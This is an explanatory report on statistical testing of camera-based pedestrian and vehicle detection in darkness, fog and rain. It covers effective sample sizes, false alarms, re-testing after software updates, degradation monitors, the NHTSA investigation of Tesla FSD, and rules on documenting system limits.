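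In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) developed a compromise for hospital patients grouped by race, age and gender, where a sample of 5,000 contained only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Their regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, a separate term for every combination of the three, and a penalty on large terms. It returns each group's own average if there is no penalty, and the same value for every group if the penalty is very heavy. They set the penalty by checking predictions against held-back data, so a group departs from the general pattern only if its results support doing so.

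For groups of 25 or fewer, this made the estimates much more accurate. The confidence intervals shrank by up to 20% and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Because the width of an interval falls with the square root of the number of tests, narrowing it by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more tests. An equivalent reduction would cut the 35,880 runs to about 23,000, still far too many to run on a track. A tester can cut the number further by assuming that results change smoothly with light level, but this could hide an abrupt change.

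Herlihy and colleagues also test whether two factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, by checking whether adding terms for pairs improves the regression's fit. A tester can do the same for darkness and rain. A negative result, however, may only mean that the sample was too small. When they detected no differences in missed cases between patient groups, they attributed this to small samples and did not conclude that the groups fared equally.

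### Why video frames are not separate tests

Consecutive video frames are not independent tests of a condition. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 1,000 images in about half a minute, but if a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to detect in one frame, the same pedestrian is probably hard to detect in the next. *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that in a standard video collection, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average between consecutive frames.

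Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number per clip, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip, or the share of the variation in results that lies between clips. ρ is 1 if every clip is all hits or all misses, and 0 if results from the same clip are no more alike than results from different clips. With 30 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, so 1,000 frames count as about 37 independent tests, hardly more than the 33 clips they came from. If there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 7.8% for 37 independent tests, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

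*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that putting 37 into the clean-record formula is an approximation, and favors a beta-binomial model, in which each clip has its own miss rate and ρ determines how widely those rates vary. In this example, that model lowers the limit to about 6%, so the approximation errs slightly on the cautious side.

A correlation of 0.9 is plausible. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, measured an average of 0.896 among questions generated from the same rule. This reduced its effective sample to about a fortieth of the nominal one and widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For video, the tester has to measure the correlation, because similar images do not always produce similar results. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found that detections varied noticeably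 between consecutive frames even when the scene had barely changed, especially with smaller models. The more the results vary between frames, the lower ρ is and the more effective tests each clip provides.

Making a clip longer adds little to the number of independent tests. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) estimates that when the correlation between frames fades with time, *k* frames are worth about k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is the number of frames over which the correlation falls to 37%. If τ is 50, a continuous clip of 1,000 frames is worth about 10 tests. Filming ten more pedestrians on different streets would help more than filming the same one for another minute.

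Track runs can be correlated too. AAA's 20 night runs with ordinary clothing used only four cars, and results differed widely from car to car. The effective sample size for estimating how new cars in general perform at night is therefore closer to 4 than to 20.

### False alarms in a large table

If a tester checks each of 120 cells at the 5% level and none has a real deficit, about 120 × 0.05 = 6 will still look deficient by chance. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%, by the formula in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025). Comparing every pair of cells would produce even more false alarms, because 120 cells form 7,140 pairs.

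The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of cells. This controls false alarms but, as *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) warns, makes real problems easier to miss. Suppose the requirement allows 5% missed detections and each cell has 50 runs. Without the correction, six misses flag a cell, and the tester catches 95% of the cells whose true miss rate is 20%. With it, flagging a cell takes ten misses, and the tester catches only 56% of them. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses a slightly less strict variant called Holm–Bonferroni. A tester who can tolerate one false alarm in every ten flagged cells can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells.

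For safety testing, adding a second round usually works better than making the first one strict. The first round should flag cells generously, because a missed deficit may lead to a death, while a false alarm only means some extra runs. If it flags ten cells, the tester can do 100 new runs in each, adding 1,000 runs to the first 6,000. The threshold, fixed before the new runs, is 12 misses in 100 after correcting for ten comparisons instead of 120. With that threshold, the tester catches 99% of the cells with a true miss rate of 20%.

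The tester must judge the new runs separately from the first ones. Those ten cells were picked because their first results were bad, but some of those results were due to bad luck and will improve next time even if nothing changes. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups in which a classifier does unusually badly, likewise searches one part of the data and tests its findings on the other. Engineers should also wait for the second round before retraining the detector, or they may credit the retraining with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

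Some of the second-round runs should go to cells that were not flagged. A cell with five misses in 50 runs is below the flagging threshold of six, but that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 20%. The cell has not been shown to meet the requirement, so it stays outside the operating envelope until more runs bring the upper limit on its miss rate below 5%.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

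A fleet manager may still want a single failure rate across all conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure per scenario as the chance of failure in a situation drawn at random from actual use. For a table of cells, this is the sum of each cell's failure rate multiplied by its share of use. The figures here are invented.

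| Cell | Share of use | Misses | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.80% |
| Lit street at night | 17% | 4 of 100 | 4% | 0.68% |
| Unlit road, rainy night | 3% | 20 of 50 | 40% | 1.20% |
| All | 100% | | | 2.7% |

Pooling the runs would give 27 misses in 450, or 6%, which is too high because the tester deliberately over-tested the hard cell. Weighting corrects for that and also shows which repairs would help most. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without making the system noticeably more reliable.

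But the weighted figure should not replace the table. At 2.7%, the detector meets a 5% requirement overall while missing two in five pedestrians on unlit roads in the rain. The weights also apply to only one place and season. If the fleet moves somewhere with darker, wetter roads and the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%, the same detector's miss rate doubles to 5.5%. Readers can calculate this new rate from the table, but not from the 2.7% alone.

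Aiming for a precise weighted figure can even distort the testing. In this example, the dry daylight cell has so much weight that it contributes more than half of the figure's statistical variance. A tester who wanted a narrower margin of error would therefore add runs in dry daylight, where the detector already works best.

### After a software update

All these limits apply only if the system stays the same. Retraining a network can worsen its performance in a condition that the retraining wasn't meant to affect, as happened with the racetrack cone detector in snow. It would still be very wasteful to discard every old result after each update, and reckless to keep them all. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) advises against assuming that an update invalidates all earlier evidence or none of it, and calls for methods that identify which evidence the update affects.

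For conventional software, engineers can often trace which evidence a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an analysis that marks whether each piece of evidence in a safety argument still holds, and then whether each claim that rests on it does. A change to the navigation display would not affect the braking evidence. But retraining a detector can alter its response to any image, so the same analysis would mark little of the perception evidence as still valid.

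Old results can still show which tests to rerun first after an update. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, start with the simulated tests that came closest to breaking a requirement before the update. They tried this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with 224 tests that take 59 hours to run. Over five updates, this order reached the first failure after 3 tests on average, compared with 5.3 in random order. It did worse than random order, taking 9 tests instead of 2.8, for an update that halved the following distance and so changed which situations were risky.

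They also tried skipping tests by rerunning only the vehicle with the smallest margin when several had similar margins in a scenario. This saved up to 3.3 hours on average but found only 78.8% of the failing tests, and in the worst case it missed 68% of them. Missing that many failures may be acceptable in a nightly check during development, but not when renewing a claim about the operating envelope. The experiments covered steering and speed control, not perception in bad weather.

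Known failures are worth rerunning with variations. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) builds a set of variations around a failure so that engineers can see whether an update removed the cause or only fixed the case they had found. If a car failed to detect a dummy at 5 lux in light rain, a tester could repeat the run with different coats, crossing speeds and rainfall rates.

Tests from one condition can sometimes count partly toward another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven through winter without failure and continues into summer. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios in the paper's example replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same,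 and the paper leaves updates to future work. The method would also be hard to use in the other direction, since few assessors would be 90% sure that winter is no more dangerous than summer.

Testers can check perception more directly by replaying recordings. They run the old and new versions on the same clips and count the pedestrians that only the old version detects. If there are none in 299 independent clips from a cell, the upper limit on newly lost detections is 1%. The new version's miss rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the newly lost share, so a cell with an old limit of 5% now has a limit of 6%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is only 90%. Replay also requires unchanged sensors and cannot test the brakes, so the cells closest to the boundary still need new track runs.

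## Detecting in operation that conditions are too poor

If tests show that a car meets its requirement down to 12 lux, there must be a way to detect on the road that the light has fallen to 8 lux. The driver may not notice, because people can often see well enough in conditions where a camera cannot. *Degradation detection* is software that checks during operation whether the sensors still work well enough. It can use five kinds of evidence.

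| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| External measurement | light sensor, rain sensor, weather service | lux, wetness of the windscreen, reported visibility |
| Image quality | camera images | scores for contrast, noise or saturation, or a label such as "fog" |
| Model uncertainty | output of one or more detectors | confidence in each object, or the spread between detectors |
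| Unfamiliar inputs | the network's internal description of an image | distance from the training data |
| Sensor disagreement | objects reported by two sensors | share of objects that only one of them reports |

### Measuring light and weather

A light sensor gives its reading in the same unit as the documented limit, so software can compare the two. But the sensor measures light at the windscreen. Under a street lamp it may read 20 lux while a pedestrian 40 metres ahead stands in 1 lux between two lamps. In low sun the reading is high, which suggests good conditions, but the camera may be saturated. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time, place and heading, but not whether a hill or a truck blocks the sun.

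Most rain sensors shine infrared light into the windscreen at an angle where dry glass reflects it back. Drops on the glass let some of the light escape. The sensor measures how wet the glass is, which also depends on the car's speed and on spray from other vehicles. That is good enough to control the wipers, but applying a rainfall limit of 10 millimetres per hour needs a separate calibration.

A weather service can warn a driver before departure, which no sensor on the car can do. But it can miss local fog, because the nearest station may be on a clear hill 20 kilometres away. Such an error matters most when conditions combine. To find a pedestrian 30 metres away, the detector in the earlier example needed 12 lux when visibility was 100 metres and 73 lux when it was 50 metres. If the service reports a visibility of 100 metres when it is actually 50, the car will treat 20 lux as ample, although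 that is less than a third of the light it needs.

### Judging the image itself

The camera's own images show the conditions on the road ahead, which readings from a distant weather station may not. But simple scores computed from those images can easily be misleading. A snow-covered field has little contrast even in clear air, and a dark road with bright lamps has high contrast.

It works better to measure something whose appearance is predictable, such as lane markings. Fog weakens contrast exponentially with distance, so two measurements are enough to estimate its density. If the markings have a contrast of 0.40 at 10 metres and 0.22 at 20 metres, the extinction coefficient is

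β = ln(0.40/0.22) / 10 = 0.06 per metre

which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. The original contrast of the paint cancels out, as long as the paint is equally worn at both distances. On a road without markings, the method has nothing to measure.

A network trained on labelled examples of fog, glare and dirt does not need markings, but it may fail in conditions that were rare in its training. Assessing parts of the image separately also helps, because a muddy patch over the sky matters less than one over the road. The software that Park and colleagues tested does this to decide how much weight to give the camera, and a carmaker could use the same assessment to trigger a warning.

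### Confidence and unfamiliar images

A detector gives confidence values only for the objects it reports, not for a pedestrian it has missed, so a detector that picks up almost nothing can report an empty road with no indication of uncertainty. The confidence values it does give also become less reliable in bad conditions. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that image classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy less closely as image corruptions became more severe.

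Measuring how far several detectors disagree gives a better signal, and groups of networks performed best in the 2019 comparison. But detectors also agree when they all miss the same object, as in the stop-sign simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, so a monitor that measured only disagreement could rate the worst scenes among the safest.

A system can get around the missing-pedestrian problem by recording how far away each vehicle is when the detector first reports it. If that distance is usually around 120 metres but the last ten vehicles were first detected at 50, conditions have probably deteriorated. Another warning sign is a tracked vehicle that vanishes from the middle of the lane. Both signals depend on traffic, so neither works on an empty road at night.

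A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new image with the training data. The network reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and the monitor measures how far they lie from their usual values. If a feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away. A full version of this calculation combines hundreds of features and accounts for correlations between them.

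However, familiarity is an imperfect guide to whether a detector will work. A car painted in an odd pattern may be easy to detect, and a detector may do badly on dark roads even if its training data included thousands of them. Some measures of familiarity also give wrong results. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tested models trained to estimate how probable an image is. Those trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Later work linked this to the simplicity of the house-number images. Fog also makes images simpler, so a monitor of this kind might rate a foggy road as especially normal.

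Christensen and colleagues derive an operational design domain from records. Their method could also detect when conditions are too poor, using measured conditions instead of images, but it would raise many false alarms where the records are sparse.

### Disagreement between sensors

Suppose a radar reports a vehicle at 90 metres and the camera does not report it until 40. Either the radar has produced a false detection or the camera's range has shrunk. One case isn't enough to tell which, but if the same happens with vehicle after vehicle and each turns out to be real, the problem is probably the camera.

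Checking whether sensors disagree works best when a condition affects one sensor far more than the other, as fog affects cameras more than radar. It works less well in heavy rain, which shortened the range of cameras, lidar and radar on the Virginia test track. Two cameras can check each other for dirt, because mud rarely covers both lenses at once, but fog dims both equally. A car with only cameras therefore can't rely on this check in fog, where it would be most useful.

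### Two seconds at 105 km/h

A car travelling at 105 km/h covers 29.2 metres every second. If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the car reaches it in 2.1 seconds. The table shows what can happen in that time on a dry road, with braking at 8 metres per second squared.

| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.5 s | 15 m | 40 km/h |
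| Driver watching the road | 1.5 s | 44 m | 87 km/h |
| Driver with an average takeover time | 2.72 s | 79 m | 105 km/h |

The last delay is the time people take to respond when an automated car needs them. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of this delay. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded more slowly when they held a phone, and faster when the alert made a sound or a vibration. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found a wide spread even without urgency: 26 drivers in a simulator, asked to take control when they felt ready, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

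Drivers of today's assistance systems have to watch the road, so many of them should do better than the average. But most of these measurements come from simulators, where participants expect something to happen. Touching the wheel also does not prove that the driver has understood the situation.

An alert triggered by detecting the obstacle therefore comes too late for every driver in the table, so the alert has to respond to the fog itself. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds before braking hard travels about 79 metres in that time and 53 metres while braking, or about 132.5 metres in total. The alert must come while the system can still detect a stopped vehicle at that distance. For a driver who needs 5 seconds, the distance is 199 metres.

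### Where to set the alarm

No monitor estimates its detection distance perfectly. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the alarm goes off when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The driver needs an immediate warning if the true distance is 133 metres, but still has room to spare at 180 metres.

| Alarm threshold | Alarm at a true 133 m | False alarm at a true 180 m |
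|---|---|---|
| 133 m | 50% | 1% |
| 150 m | 80% | 7% |
| 166 m | 95% | 24% |
| 180 m | 99% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 133 to 166 metres nearly doubles the share of timely warnings, but multiplies the false alarms by about 25. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often each condition occurs. If stretches of road at 180 metres are ten times as common as stretches at 133, about 16% of alarms are false with the lower threshold and about 70% with the higher one. If seven in ten warnings are needless, drivers will probably start to ignore warnings, including the timely ones.

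Averaging the estimates over a second removes some of the random error, but a car at 105 km/h travels 29 metres in that time. Averaging doesn't remove persistent errors, such as those caused by a worn lane marking that stays in view.

Combining monitors still involves a trade-off between missing bad conditions and giving false alarms. For example, two monitors might each catch 80% of bad conditions and give false alarms 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, sounding an alarm when either one triggers catches 96% of bad conditions but gives false alarms almost 10% of the time. Requiring both to trigger cuts false alarms to 0.25% but catches only 64% of bad conditions. A better monitor would reduce both kinds of error, but a maker can only show that it has one by publishing both error rates at the same threshold.

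### Slowing, handing over, stopping or refusing to start

The system can slow down to give the driver more time. At 58 km/h, a driver with the average takeover time can stop within 60 metres on a dry road. Braking gently from 105 to 58 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 6.5 seconds and 148 metres, so a car that starts to slow only inside the fog bank is going too fast for that whole distance. Slowing is still the best first response in most cases, because it helps whether or not the driver reacts. But slowing for a false alarm irritates drivers, and braking hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision.

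Handing control to the driver works if the driver can do better than the system. With glare that may be true, since a driver can lower the visor. In dense fog the driver can't see a stopped vehicle either, and mostly helps by deciding to slow down. United Nations rules on automated lane keeping generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop on its own. At 105 km/h the car travels 292 metres in ten seconds, and the system has to keep driving safely over that distance in conditions it has just classified as too poor.

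Whether switching off is acceptable depends on what the system was doing. When the Subaru in ADAC's hall warned of poor visibility and switched off its emergency braking, the driver was already doing the steering and braking. If a system that steers the car switches off without enough notice, the car has no one steering it until the driver takes over.

A car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. By the figures in the table above, an attentive driver who approaches at 105 km/h and first sees the stopped car at 60 metres hits it at 87 km/h. Stopping on the hard shoulder or at the next exit is much safer, but the car has to get there with impaired sensors. An aircraft on approach has a better option, because it can climb away and try again. Software that searches satellite images can simply mark an image as too poor to use.

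Refusing to start avoids all of these risks. It suits a shuttle on a fixed route whose operator can wait an hour for fog to lift. For a private car, it depends on a forecast and doesn't help if fog forms halfway through the trip.

### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

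On 28 November 2023, a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed the federally required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. It was based on four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One was the fatal crash, and another involved a reported injury.

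On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The number of vehicles rose to 3,203,754, at least partly because the case now includes the 2025 and 2026 models. The number of crashes rose to nine, the number of deaths remained at one, and NHTSA listed six more recent incidents to examine.

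In the crashes that the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the software did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The public documents don't give the warning times in seconds, so outsiders can't compare them with measured takeover times.

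Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA had concerns about both the original and the updated system, and did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

These findings are strong evidence that the system sometimes fails, but they don't show how often. A driver who gets a timely warning and takes over leaves no crash report, so the crash reports include only failures. The count of failures may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would need to know how many times FSD cars entered fog, dust or glare, and how often the alert came in time.

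#### Tesla's side

Tesla has defended camera-only driving on two grounds. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, and that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution. The first argument has some support, since a poor sensor can worsen the output of good ones, but software can avoid this by giving the poor sensor less weight, without the sensor being removed. The second depends on the car detecting when it can no longer see the road, an ability the investigation calls into question.

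In a companion document that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. This presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of an image processed for viewing. That could well help, because such processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But "eliminates" is probably too strong, because the method can't recover detail from a pixel that was already full or remove sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen. It also doesn't address fog and dust, which weaken the light before it reaches the camera.

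Little more of Tesla's case is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answer secret permanently, arguing that competitors could copy its methods and that others could use the material to smear its brand. A later answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The agency can still use this evidence, but outsiders can't check whether it supports Tesla.

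#### Darkness that headlights can clear

The investigation covers less than its title suggests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources that prevent the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear general rain, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. NHTSA used the same footnote in its first request, in November 2024.

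An ordinary dark road therefore seems to fall outside the investigation, even if the car detects nothing on it. The reasoning makes sense for a human driver, but low beams were not enough for the Honda CR-V's software on the test track. The investigation is unlikely to establish how well FSD detects pedestrians at night, whatever it concludes about fog and glare.

#### The July request and what followed

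In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the information needed for a time budget. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long until the system alerts the driver, and how long from the alert until it disengages. Tesla also has to say whether the car brakes or steers at that point, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. For each crash, NHTSA wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

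In its letter, the agency also asks about the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. It requests the thresholds for two pieces of Tesla software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with their counts of correct and false detections and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. Tesla's degradation detection therefore appears to be at least partly a trained image classifier. Tesla must also list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and say whether each led to more missed detections. The agency also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

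The answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer 8 of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. The questions about warning times and classifier thresholds were still due in August. By early December, none of the answers appeared to be public, and there was no sign of a recall or of the case being closed. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis in October.

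Tesla has continued to change the software. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from 21 November in which Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather, without giving a figure, and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The 25-fold figure is an average over all driving, so it could be correct even if the alerts in fog came as late as before.

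## Writing the limits down for operators

A driver who knows in advance that a car's pedestrian detection fails in fog can slow down without waiting for an alert, but the limit must be written in a form the driver can apply. Germany's traffic code has a short rule of this kind. When fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, drivers may go no faster than 50 km/h. Marker posts on German country roads usually stand 50 metres apart, so a driver who can't see the next post knows that the limit applies.

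### From owner's manuals to test reports

Most advice about driver assistance is vague about its limits. BFU's *Fahrerassistenzsysteme richtig nutzen* (2026), a leaflet from the Swiss accident-prevention bureau, warns that bad weather "kann die Sensoren einschränken" (can limit the sensors). It tells drivers to find out the limits of their own car's systems and to ask a garage if they are unsure. This is sensible for a one-page leaflet covering cars, motorcycles and e-bikes, but a garage can only pass on what the manufacturer has published. Tesla's owner's manuals warn that heavy rain, snow or fog can impair its driver assistance, without saying how heavy the rain has to be. Because such a warning covers almost any crash in bad weather, it protects the manufacturer better than the driver.

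Advertising can contradict even these warnings. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA lists 15 public statements about FSD, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". "Can operate" might mean only that the software stays switched on. For each statement, the agency asks whether it matches what Tesla designed the system to do and, separately, whether it matches what Tesla has shown the system can do in testing or on the road. The difference between these two questions is close to the difference between an ODD and an operating envelope.

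Published ODD statements tend to mix usable limits with vague ones. In June 2023 California approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives in motorway traffic without constant supervision, for use in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. A driver can check both limits. The approval also excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. The last exclusion is circular, so the driver has to rely on the car to detect unsuitable weather. The Capri shuttle's numerical limits for wind and rain were more precise. But even a precise ODD statement gives only the conditions the maker intends the system to handle. It doesn't include how many tests the maker ran or how many failed.

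Pilots get better information. Boeing's limits for automatic landings by the 737NG in poor visibility include a headwind of 25 knots and a crosswind of 20 knots, and control towers also report wind in knots. Light-aircraft handbooks also show pilots where testing stopped. Cessna's handbook for the 172S lists a "maximum demonstrated crosswind" of 15 knots, at which test pilots showed they had adequate control, and notes that this value is "not considered to be limiting". The aeroplane may well cope with 18 knots, but the handbook contains no evidence of this.

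In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that report a machine-learning model's intended use and its performance for different groups and conditions. They noted that face detection often gets worse in low light. Their example card, for a smile detector, lists lighting as a potentially relevant factor but reports results only by age and gender, because the photographs had no labels for lighting.

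In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation far less often than the section on training. Developers of large language models now publish system cards, some of them hundreds of pages long, but these mostly cover misuse, dangerous capabilities and the model's behaviour. A maker of a pedestrian detector could still use the 2019 model card format, replacing age groups with light levels and rainfall rates.

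Military test reports may contain the figures an operator needs, but outsiders rarely see them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation publishes an annual report, and for fiscal year 2021 it also produced a fuller version for officials only. For Maven, the public has a few percentages from journalists and no table of results by condition.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to document limits. It requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy users can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" that accuracy. This wording is from the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

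On a narrow reading, this requires a list of circumstances but no accuracy figure for each, although the article does require providers to report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". A provider could write that its detector is 97% accurate and that fog may reduce accuracy. An authority could still reject the sentence about fog, because the instructions must also be complete and clear. Recital 72 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, supports this stricter reading. It calls for a high-risk system to be designed to help deployers, the organisations that use it, understand its strengths and limitations, and few could do so from a warning without numbers.

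No provider has to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

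Even then, Article 13 will not apply directly to cars, airliners or Maven. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. Only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 13, apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on vehicle and aviation safety. The final provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, amend those laws so that later rules under them must take the high-risk requirements into account. A carmaker will therefore face a similar duty only if the Commission writes one into vehicle law. Article 13 is more likely to cover a roadside camera that closes a tunnel lane when it detects a stopped car, because Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic.

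### The United Nations rules

*UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under it in April 2026, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The regulation does not cover cars sold in the United States.

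The manufacturer must define "system boundaries", the "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions" within which the system is designed to help. It must describe them in detail to the approval authority, along with how the system detects each one and what happens if the system stays active beyond it. If the system can't detect a boundary, such as when rain exceeds its limit, the manufacturer must document this and justify why operation is still safe. When the system detects that a boundary is near, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", though the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds.

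Drivers are entitled to less information than the authority. The manufacturer must give them free, non-technical information about the system's limitations and boundaries and about what the car does when it reaches or exceeds them, and must not mislead them about those limits. But UNECE does not require this material to include test counts, failure rates or the measurable limits that the authority receives. The authority's file could specify 10 millimetres of rain per hour while the driver's leaflet warns of "heavy rain". An April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would amend the paragraphs on system boundaries.

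Cars that drive without a supervising driver come under newer rules. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global framework for automated driving. Countries still have to bring it into their own law, and Canada is expected to update its vehicle standards over the coming years. A parallel text, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, so it will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

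GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that both texts rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on monitoring in service and the maker's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. This lets a maker set limits that suit its own vehicle, but the most detailed account of those limits will be in a file between the maker and the authority, which passengers and remote supervisors may never see. Guidance on what evidence to provide was still in draft in the spring, with a revised version due that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

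### Aviation and defence guidance

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects makers to tell the crew when an AI system is operating in unsafe conditions. It also expects training and instructions to cover what the crew should do when a monitor reports that the system has left its ODD. The paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

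In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and renewed testing after software changes. It also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The directive doesn't specify a format for this information, so a commander could receive a table of failure rates or a paragraph of cautions. A department manual from December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems more generally.

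### The regulator's questions as a checklist

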